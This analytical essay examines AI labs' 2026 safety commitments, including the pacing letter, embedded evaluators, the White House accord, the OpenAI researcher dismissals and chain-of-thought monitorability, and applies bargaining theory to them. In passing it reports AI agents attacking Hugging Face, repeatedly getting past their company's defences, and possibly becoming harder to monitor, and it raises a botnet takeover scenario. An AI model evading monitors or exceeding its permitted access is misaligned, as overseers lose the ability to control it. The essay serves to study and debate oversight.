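The signers wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes their warning that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress.

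On the first day 1,134 people signed the letter, 867 by name and 267 anonymously, according to akrolsmir's saved copy of the signatory list for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total had reached 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison blogged about it. Dario Amodei signed, as did his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and Pachocki of OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, which would be about 30% of the later total. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

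### What the letter changed for the leaders

Company leaders helped to create the letter, so it was not simply pressure from below. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told journalists the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and he had already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Helmut Schmidt was in a similar position at Bonn in 1978, when he privately agreed with the people pressing him. How much of the text came from executives and how much from staff is not public.

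The letter probably widened the range of agreements that leaders could accept. A chief executive considering a joint slowdown has to ask whether the company's best engineers would tolerate it or leave for a company that had not joined. After July, Altman and Amodei had good evidence that many of them would tolerate it. Axios reported that the signers also accepted that no developer could realistically slow down alone. This is Putnam's synergistic linkage, in which people accept a sacrifice because an outside agreement imposes it on a competitor too.

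But the signers did little to rule out a weak agreement. They set no deadline or maximum speed and did not threaten to resign, whereas the safety staff in the earlier example would reject any delay shorter than six weeks. They also conceded that nobody could slow down alone, which gave their employers a respectable reason not to try. Most of them gave up little by signing, and their signatures don't show how they would react if a slowdown cut the value of their shares. The 267 anonymous signers may have thought even a signature was risky, though some may have wanted only privacy.

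### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for having become more cautious. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

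1. Each leading developer gives embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These are outside assessors who work inside the company, check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

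Anthropic committed only to the first step, admitting outside evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) describes the evaluators Amodei had in mind. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could approach employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because it disliked them. For the second step, slowing development, Amodei wanted the US government to exempt the companies from antitrust law, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. He also suggested an international "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, though he thought this was barely possible.

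Infobae's article points out that Anthropic was offering to let outsiders monitor it, not to slow down. Amodei did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. Anthropic's registration statement, published six weeks later, leaves the company free to do so but does not oblige it to. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors, and a company that believes this will find it very hard to slow down first.

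### Why the evaluators come first

Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer both slowing down to both racing, but each gains most if it races while the other slows. So an agreement depends on how quickly one side would notice the other cheating.

Suppose a company gains *g* for every month that it secretly exceeds an agreed speed limit, and loses *L* once its rival finds out and abandons the limit. If discovery takes *d* months, cheating pays when *gd* > *L*. With a gain of $200 million a month and a loss of $1 billion, a company that cheats for six months before being discovered gains $1.2 billion and comes out ahead. If evaluators would expose the cheating after two months, the company would gain only $400 million, less than it would lose. Amodei makes the same point when he calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise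 about pace.

The calculation assumes that the rival can still hurt the cheater after finding out. If AI systems improve themselves quickly enough, a two-month lead might be permanent, and *L* would be close to zero. Evaluators would then have to spot preparations for cheating, such as an unexplained block of computing power, before the cheating began.

### Altman's matching promise

Altman replied the same day that he agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and that this had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He called evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would have them too, Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Elon Musk, whose xAI would have to join any industry-wide limit, endorsed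 Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. He might therefore prefer a deal that limited releases to one that limited training.

Amodei (2026) suggests in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that rivals match each other's promises because they compete for recruits. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one company can strengthen the safety faction at another by giving its managers a recruitment problem. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name a safety practice because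 they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

Recruits mostly see the announcement, however. They can't easily compare what two companies let an evaluator read, so a company can satisfy them with a matching promise and settle the details later. Altman's promise also required little of OpenAI until somebody had to decide which documents, systems and employees the evaluators could reach.

### The White House accord

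Before OpenAI settled those details, it signed a second promise. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text is entirely voluntary, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

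The companies agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, including for unauthorised hacking. An internal team will check that the monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will also check it, and an independent board committee will receive reports from both and make sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method and creates no government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

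The third layer is much narrower than what Altman had promised 17 days earlier. An auditor can test whether a monitoring system works without having a desk, a badge or the freedom to talk to staff. The accord may still have been a step forward for Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but it gave OpenAI an easier standard to measure itself against.

The fourth layer could be more useful than it looks, because outside evaluators who report to a board committee can give directors findings that are too sensitive to publish. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so a confidential report to it might matter more than a public one with the evidence removed.

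### The dismissal of three researchers

Two days after the accord, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. She says she coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

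OpenAI said that the three dismissed safety team members had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust its work depends on. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later said it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly violated its rules on handling information. OpenAI did not give the specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

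Korbak's account does connect them. He says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak and colleagues add that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on, and that he tried to follow the policies in place at the time. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the mailbox for recruiting and asked for her access to be removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not remove it. She says she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

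All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. They mention a rumour about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

On 8 October they published a letter to three bodies that help oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise about embedded evaluators, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. In Hirschman's terms, they were using voice after an involuntary exit. None of the three has an obvious power to settle a personnel dispute, but the Safety and Security Committee could ask whether safety staff still felt able to speak.

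Both accounts may be partly true. Someone can follow a team's customs in good faith and still break a written rule, particularly if the rule is new. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding details about former employees, and the researchers want to defend their reputations. The dispute would be easier to judge with the policies that applied at the time, the messages in question, and evidence of how OpenAI treated others who did the same things.

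Colleagues who stayed have to decide what is safe to say without this evidence. Wang warned them that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". If OpenAI is right about the misconduct, she is frightening them needlessly, but the company could reassure them by publishing the rule without discussing the three cases. That would also help evaluators, who depend on employees who are willing to talk.

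### A commitment to keep models' reasoning readable

When Balesni lost his job, he was working on an agreement between companies about the "chain of thought", the working that many AI models write out step by step before they answer. A person or another AI system can read this text and may catch a model planning to cheat. The safeguard is useful only while the text reflects how the model reaches its answer, and it would disappear if developers built models that reasoned in internal numbers nobody could read.

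Before they joined OpenAI, the three researchers had started a position paper on the subject, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, with people from across the industry. Two of the three were lead authors. At OpenAI, Balesni worked on commitments by several companies to prevent the loss of this ability, including limits on designs that nobody could monitor. He says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. The letter does not name those people or the other companies, and it includes no draft terms.

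The commitment would face the same dilemma as a promise about speed. If unreadable reasoning were cheaper or more effective, a company that gave it up alone would fall behind. Pachocki had publicly called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor, so the goal had at least one powerful supporter at OpenAI. But an executive can support a goal without approving every document that an employee shares to reach it, and the two sides' accounts may differ on this point.

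The researchers deny leaking the story to The Information, and one reason they give is that the article undermined their work. They do not explain how. Presumably other companies would be slower to accept a limit if they thought OpenAI was already developing what it proposed to restrict.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's essay. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says the company encourages this. The evaluators do not have access to customer data, legally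 privileged material or details of model architecture.

METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what it removed.

These terms followed hard bargaining. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own conditions, including private interviews with staff. This was a version of Schelling's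 tactic, since METR would then have found it embarrassing to accept much less.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less than it gives METR. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A tier between SecureBio's and METR's allows publication without approval.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, and he expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also answer to a regulator, and the bank cannot choose them. Anthropic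 chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, which gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

With model architecture excluded from review, an evaluator would struggle to confirm that a company had kept a future promise not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. METR could test whether a model's written reasoning matches its behaviour, but that would catch a breach later and with less certainty than examining the design.

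### What OpenAI delivered

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research studies whether AI models deceive their users, and Transluce and Goodfire build tools for examining how models behave and what happens inside them. The fourth, METR, was already at Anthropic. The comparison below uses the terms that Mowshowitz collected from the organisations' announcements, along with two news reports, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

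| Promise or agreement | Access | Duration | Publication and redaction | What critics say is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's promise, September | "Employee-like" | Ongoing | No detailed terms | Clear definition of access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people; selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Free contact with staff; internal messages |
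| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Short pilot on one training run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | The broader survey of misbehaviour that METR proposed, and internal incidents |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, some staff | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Longer and deeper access |
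| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Short pilot | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Distance from OpenAI, since the work resembles a contract |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; tools close to those of internal risk teams | Ongoing | METR publishes without approval; narrow redactions that it may criticise | More people |

OpenAI gives access to more organisations, with a useful range of skills. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said the assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models that OpenAI's researchers use. This is more than developers normally showed outsiders a year earlier.

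This is still far less than employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message one another. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check was the first task on Amodei's list and would do the most to make a safety commitment binding.

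The rules about conversations are especially restrictive. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell an Apollo researcher that somebody switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the engineer and researcher have a substantive conversation. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still cannot publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, for example from computer records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

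There are decent reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong, and an unconfirmed story could damage the company or the evaluator. OpenAI also says assessors may ask to speak to people not on the list. But an engineer who knows management will hear about the conversation may decline to have it, particularly a few weeks after the company dismissed Korbak. Korbak thought Altman's September promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

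OpenAI replied that nobody had yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen these relationships. Its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, linked the agreements to the White House accord, "where we agreed to independent assessments of our safety controls". Mowshowitz notes that the company did not mention Altman's promise. OpenAI has probably done what it agreed to in the accord, and perhaps more, but so far it has done much less than Altman promised. Putnam describes leaders who use an outside agreement to obtain more at home than they otherwise could, whereas OpenAI appears to have used one to justify doing less than its chief executive had offered.

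The agreements came just after California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro. It reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety and called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested these claims yet, but a company facing such a lawsuit has a reason to invite respected outsiders in and a reason to worry about what they might write down.

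### Who had to accept the promises and carry them out

Amodei and Altman made parallel public promises but never signed an agreement with each other. Each then had to negotiate with evaluators and get his own company to cooperate. Legal staff worry about disclosure, security teams about theft, and research leaders about revealing the training methods that give them an advantage. One of Reuters' sources said the main difficulty was that evaluators often need the information a company most wants to protect in order to judge a risk. Once the legal, security and research teams have agreed, staff still have to open the accounts and answer the evaluators' questions, and a team that replies slowly can weaken the access without refusing anything.

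In his last week at OpenAI, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why, since Altman had already promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that nobody had a good answer.

One explanation is involuntary defection, in which Altman meant what he wrote but his lawyers and security staff would not accept it. They had stronger grounds than usual that autumn, because OpenAI's own agents kept getting past its defences. Voluntary defection is also possible, because a chief executive can normally tell his staff to grant six people access to Slack. Or OpenAI may really regard the pilots as a first phase and have only delayed keeping its promise. The next agreements should help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI and Transluce intend their follow-up to cover how test results affect decisions to release a model, and METR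 has asked to study internal incidents. If OpenAI still refuses such access after a successful pilot, it can no longer convincingly say that it needs time to set up the programme.

Employees as well as leaders made contacts outside their companies. People at rival companies signed the same letter, Balesni discussed limits with people elsewhere, and Korbak talked to METR as part of his job. Putnam's basic model excludes such contacts, because the chief negotiators are the only link between the two sides. These contacts can help a great deal in technical matters. Researchers can find out which limits are workable before any chief executive has to defend one in public, and an evaluator can learn from a casual remark which records to ask for.

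Employees' conversations with outsiders also weaken the leaders' bargaining position. A chief executive who tells a rival or an evaluator that his security team will never allow something is less convincing if members of that team have already said they would. Employees may also reveal a trade secret or give outsiders the false impression that the company has agreed to something. A company therefore has both an honest and a self-serving reason to control these conversations, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one is motivating it. OpenAI's list of approved contacts serves both purposes.

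### Amodei's proposal for a law

In November Amodei suggested that legislation should replace voluntary promises. He outlined five elements: mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to control the pace of frontier development. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this outline voluntarily and hopes to formalise these steps over time. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes it is possible to build AI safely, but added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

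A law could address several weaknesses in the autumn's agreements. It could define employee-like access, protect employees who talk to evaluators, and stop a developer from replacing evaluators it finds too critical. It could also apply the same limits to every American developer, so that a cautious chief executive would not have to persuade investors to accept falling behind. It would not cover foreign developers, which is the reason for Amodei's third step.

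The companies would also help write the law, and the same factions would take part. A legal department that resisted giving METR access to internal messages can ask a legislator to exempt them from the law. Mowshowitz objects more fundamentally that Anthropic is racing to build the technology while encouraging others to be careful, and he thinks the level of care it aims for is still badly inadequate. On his view, a law requiring every company to follow Anthropic's present practices would make these promises harder to break but still too weak.

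## Where the bargaining models fit companies and where they fail

Amodei's proposed law would give people outside an AI company a say in whether it could drop a safety commitment. A comparison of the seven cases shows that outsiders have rarely had one so far.

| Case | Commitment | Who demanded it | Who could amend it | Who had to carry it out | What it cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
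| Google's weapons pledge | No AI for weapons | Employees | Google's leaders | Google Cloud and its engineers | Little at first, later some military business | Leaders withdrew it in 2025 |
| OpenAI's non-profit control | A board that could dismiss the chief executive for the sake of the mission | OpenAI's founders | The directors, under the eye of two attorneys general | Managers, staff and Microsoft | Using it put in doubt a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion | Altman returned within five days; new written terms followed in 2025 |
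| OpenAI's computing power | A fifth of its 2023 computing power for alignment | Apparently its alignment researchers | Executives | The executives who allocated chips | Chips that other teams wanted | The team got far less, and OpenAI disbanded it |
| Anthropic's pause | No training without adequate safeguards | Its own leaders, using ideas developed with METR | The board, after consulting the trust | Executives and researchers | Possibly years without a better model | The board removed it before it stopped any training |
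| Anthropic's share structure | A trust that elects most directors | The founders | The trust must normally consent | Directors and managers | Little so far | Nobody has yet used it to order a pause |
| OpenAI's risk thresholds | Restrict or halt dangerous models | OpenAI's leaders, and later state law | Executives | Research and security teams | Weeks of training and a withheld flagship | OpenAI delayed, then released a stronger model |
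| Promises between rivals | Employee-like access for evaluators | Amodei, after a staff letter on pacing | Each company's leaders | Legal, security and research staff | Exposure of trade secrets | Anthropic delivered most of it, OpenAI much less |

In four of the cases (Google's pledge, OpenAI's computing power, OpenAI's thresholds, and the promises about evaluators), the company's leaders could change the terms without anyone else's vote, which makes a chief executive little like a president who needs the Senate's approval. Seven cases cannot establish a general rule, especially since they all became public, and a company that quietly keeps an expensive promise may never make the news.

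### Ratifiers whom the leader can replace

Putnam's negotiators had to deal with the legislators, ministries and unions already in place. Carter, for example, could offer a senator public works but could not replace him with someone friendlier.

A chief executive can often replace the head of an internal group. In the earlier example, companies A and B could not agree on a delay when all three of A's groups had to accept it, because A's product team would accept no more than 10 weeks. If A's chief executive replaces the head of product with someone who will accept 14, A's win-set grows from 6–10 weeks to 6–14, and a deal at 12 to 14 weeks becomes possible. Replacing the head of safety with someone less demanding would instead let A agree to a token delay.

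Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits Putnam's assumption fairly well. The trustees elect their own successors, and the founders cannot remove the directors the trustees appoint, although founders and employees may together be able to overrule the trust. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not fit, because the company's leaders choose its members and can decide without it. Its members may still speak frankly, but a leader who tells an outsider about their objections could have replaced the members who raised them.

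The power to dismiss someone matters less when it is hard to use. A researcher whom a company cannot easily replace may bargain more like a senator than like an ordinary employee. Google, for example, could replace a product manager far more easily than it could replace Jeff Dean while he was helping to lead the Gemini project. California also now forbids large developers to punish safety staff for reporting certain dangers.

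### Votes that nobody counts

Putnam counted informal acceptance as ratification, so his model can apply without a formal vote. But it assumes that a leader can work out beforehand what will pass, which a known voting rule makes possible. Anthropic's changes to its safety policy fit this assumption, since everyone knows that the directors must approve them. Google's contracts do not, because no rule set how many signatures would stop one. More than 4,000 signatures helped to end Google's work on Project Maven in 2018, while about 1,000 failed to stop the classified contract of 2026.

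OpenAI's board faced both kinds of ratification in the same week of 2023. The directors knew that four votes out of six would dismiss Altman. They did not know how the staff would react, and Sutskever, who had worked with the staff for years, misjudged their reaction.

Without a known rule, the model can be made to fit any outcome after the event, because one can always say that a deal that collapsed was outside the win-set and a deal that survived was inside it. Testing the model requires naming in advance the group that could block a decision. Turner came close when he identified Dean before Google signed its contract, but that prediction was never clearly tested.

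### Promises with no second party

A treaty stays in force partly because another government must agree before its terms change. OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California work similarly, since OpenAI can ask for easier terms but needs the officials to agree.

Its promise of computing power had no such protection. The announcement named no outside party, and executives reconsidered the promise with every quarterly budget. Anthropic's pause pledge lasted longer, but the company's board could remove it without asking anyone who had relied on it. Google's employees were closer to being a second party, since the company made its weapons pledge in response to their demand, but they got no right to veto changes to it.

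Probably the most serious mismatch between the models and these companies is that most safety commitments are unilateral promises. Even a coalition agreement has at least two signatories, and the partner who loses by a change can bring down the government. Putnam's idea of defection is harder to apply to a unilateral promise because it is unclear who gave up what in exchange. Some people did take jobs at Anthropic because of its pause pledge, which is a kind of exchange, but they could not undo that decision when the pledge disappeared.

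### Shared equity

Parties in a coalition compete for voters, so one may gain when another loses, whereas an AI company's employees and investors mostly gain and lose together. Suppose a safety researcher owns $2 million of shares and thinks a three-month delay would lower the price by 5%. She would expect the delay to cost her $100,000, which gives her a reason not to recommend it even if nobody pressures her.

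The assumption that factions have distinct interests fit Google in 2018 best. Maven was so small beside Google's other business that refusing it hardly affected the value of anyone's shares, so employees could act on what they thought of drones. The assumption was least accurate at OpenAI in November 2023, when salespeople, engineers and safety researchers were all waiting for the same share sale.

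Shared equity may also mean that a company has fewer effective veto players than it appears to. On Tsebelis's reasoning, a second group with the same preference as the first adds no stability, so five review committees whose members all fear the same fall in the share price might protect a commitment little better than one. Equity does not remove every disagreement. Many shareholders signed the July letter, though they risked little by signing.

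### Leaving for a rival

In Putnam's model, groups that dislike an agreement stay in the country and vote against it. DeepMind was in roughly that position after 2014, because Google owned the laboratory and it could not leave as an organisation. OpenAI's staff were able to leave together: one group left to found Anthropic, and in 2023 nearly all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft.

A threat to leave shrinks the range of decisions a leader can carry out, but an actual departure may widen it. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, 40 of them oppose weakening a safeguard, and management will back down if more than a third object. If 15 of the 40 resign in protest, only 25 of the remaining 85 object, or 29%, and management goes ahead. The 15 may do more good at their new employer, but their resignations made it easier for the company to weaken the safeguard. A model in which everybody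 stays cannot show this effect.

### Whether tied hands help a negotiator

Executives sometimes tell outsiders that their board, lawyers or staff would never accept a proposal. Schelling argued that such constraints can help a negotiator win better terms. Political scientists call this claim the Schelling conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed.

*Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993) collected eleven case studies of international negotiations, on subjects from nuclear missiles in Europe to IMF loans. In his concluding chapter, Peter Evans found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose, and that it seldom worked when they did. One likely reason is that a leader who stirs up opposition at home cannot easily calm it if the other side refuses to concede. The political scientist Dan Reiter goes further in *Untied Hands*, arguing that states do not tie their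 hands to make commitments to go to war more credible. That is only indirect evidence about agreements, because a treaty needs ratification by the people who would have to carry it out, while a threat to fight does not.

These findings concern constraints that leaders create for themselves. A leader may still benefit from a constraint that already exists, and mathematical models mostly deal with that case. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) examines bargaining when both negotiators face opposition at home. If one faces a high constraint and the other only a low or medium one, the first gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, and the second gets a worse one. But when the negotiators lack full information, the result can be the opposite of what Schelling's reasoning predicts.

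Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, argues that Putnam's account is incomplete because a small win-set rules out bad deals but may also rule out good ones, so its net effect on the negotiator is unclear. He also drops the assumption that ratifiers only compare a deal with having none. Suppose a board would rather accept any delay than have no agreement. In most earlier models, such a board has no influence because it will approve whatever the chief executive brings back. In Humphreys's model, it can reject a 10-week delay because it expects a better offer next month. The other side knows this and offers more at the start.

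With ratifiers like these, Humphreys finds that the constraint helps the negotiator in a very wide range of cases in which everyone loses by having no agreement. The exceptions arise when negotiators are very impatient and the issue is hard to divide. Some negotiations between AI companies may come close to meeting both conditions. A company that fears falling behind loses a great deal with each month of talks, and a question such as whether to allow a certain model design may have only two answers, although a delay measured in weeks is much easier to divide.

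A leader's concern about keeping their job can also prevent a deal. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) examines the supposed advantage of hawkish leaders when voters choose candidates by how they expect them to perform. Hawks may then reject deals that would immediately benefit both sides, and in extreme cases they accept worse deals than doves would.

This suggests that a chief executive gains most from citing a constraint that outsiders can verify and that he cannot remove. "Our board must approve this, and I did not appoint most of it" is stronger than "my team would hate it", because an outsider might reasonably ask whether the team's objections have stopped him before. If both companies have strict boards, the advantage may disappear, and the talks may fail.

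The same constraint can frighten the other side away, as the Maven revolt did with some Pentagon officials. Any bargaining advantage the revolt gave Google over contract terms would have been worthless if the Pentagon had decided it could not rely on the company to finish the work.

### Formal and real authority

Economists who study organisations have other explanations for why a person with the right to decide may not get their way. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe a superior and a subordinate who must choose one of several projects. Some would be very harmful, so an uninformed superior will not pick one at random. She does best to approve the project the subordinate recommends, provided that their aims are not too far apart. He then has real authority, although she keeps the formal right to overrule him.

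The superior learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If a chief executive understands 20% of safety decisions well enough to judge them alone, and the staff understand 90%, the staff's recommendation prevails in 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of cases. If the chief executive studies harder and raises *E* to 60%, the staff's share falls to 36%, even if they work as hard as before.

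Subordinates will probably investigate less when their superior is more likely to be informed. If *E* is the probability that she is informed and *b* is what a subordinate gains when his preferred project goes ahead, extra effort to become informed is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him at the margin. Raising *E* from 20% to 60% halves that value, from 0.8*b* to 0.4*b*. A chief executive who examines every recommendation may therefore gain control but have staff who investigate less. Giving subordinates formal authority restores their initiative, but the superior must then accept choices she would not have made.

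Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior and an urgent decision. Both are common at AI companies. Urgency can help or hurt safety staff, however, because it strengthens whoever prepared the documents for the decision. They give the example of directors who have to approve an annual report because they took no interest until the documents arrived. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee similarly risks having to approve a model if it first looks closely at it in the week of its launch.

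The committee's power also resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. A subordinate may start a project without permission, and the superior can stop it later at some cost, so she stops it only if the loss from letting it continue exceeds that cost. If cancelling a launch would cost OpenAI the equivalent of $300 million, a committee that counts this cost will allow any launch whose risk it values at less than that. Requiring approval before anyone announces the launch would lower the cost of refusing it.

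Their analysis of communication also applies to OpenAI's decision to put safety staff under its research leadership. When a subordinate tells his superior more, he makes it easier for her to overrule him. If their aims differ greatly, he may prefer to keep quiet, whereas someone with independent authority can share what he knows without that risk. If their aims are close and explaining things takes effort, subordination may encourage him to share more. Mark Chen's argument for the merger is therefore strongest if research leaders and safety staff already want much the same thing. If they don't, the merger could bring safety staff into more meetings but make them less willing to share what they know.

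### The costs of internal lobbying

In the Superalignment team's case, executives already had the authority and heard the arguments every quarter. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explained why such arrangements lead to losses in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990). They called these losses influence costs, which arise when people inside an organisation try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, when they succeed, and when the organisation defends itself against them.

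Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a promotion. A company would like to promise the job to the most productive worker, to make everybody work harder. When the time comes, it would rather appoint the candidate with the best qualifications. Workers foresee this and spend their time improving their credentials. Milgrom and Roberts conclude that "commitments are impossible" as long as those at the centre keep the right to intervene case by case, if only because nobody can write a complete contract.

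A quarterly budget for computing power has the same effect. If the 25 members of a safety team each spend one day a week arguing for chips, the company loses the work of five researchers, whoever gets the chips. Every team also has a reason to exaggerate its needs. Karnofsky described a related distortion at Anthropic, where people assessing a model knew that an alarming conclusion might stop the company.

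One remedy is to leave less to argue about. The same chapter describes how De Beers sold rough diamonds in the 1980s. It made up a box of stones for each buyer and set a price, which the buyer could only accept or refuse for the whole box. Buyers who refused were not invited back. This saved both sides from examining and haggling over every stone. A fixed allocation of chips would save a safety team similar effort, though the team would suffer if the company had misjudged its needs.

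The theory fits safety disputes less well when lobbying is a warning. Milgrom and Roberts wrote about people seeking private advantage, but a researcher who keeps returning to the chief executive's office may be right about a dangerous model. According to Laura Nolan, Google reduced internal argument by closing mailing lists after 2018. Executives can seldom tell in advance which complaints are worth hearing, so a step like this may save time but also keep them from learning something they need to know.

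### A promise that the boss can always take back

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, assume that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. The boss can still promise not to interfere, but no court will enforce the promise, so it lasts only if keeping it is worth more to the boss than breaking it. *Hands Off!*, a working paper on organisational design, likewise calls delegation credible when it is rational for managers not to overrule staff and everyone knows this.

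In its simplest form, the condition compares a gain today with a series of smaller benefits later. Let *G* be the one-time gain from overruling and *V* the value of continued trust in each later period. Let *δ* be the weight the boss gives to the next period relative to this one, between 0 and 1. Trust is then worth *δV* next period, *δ*²*V* in the period after, and so on, which adds up to *δV*/(1 − *δ*). The promise holds if

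*G* ≤ [*δ*/(1 − *δ*)] × *V*.

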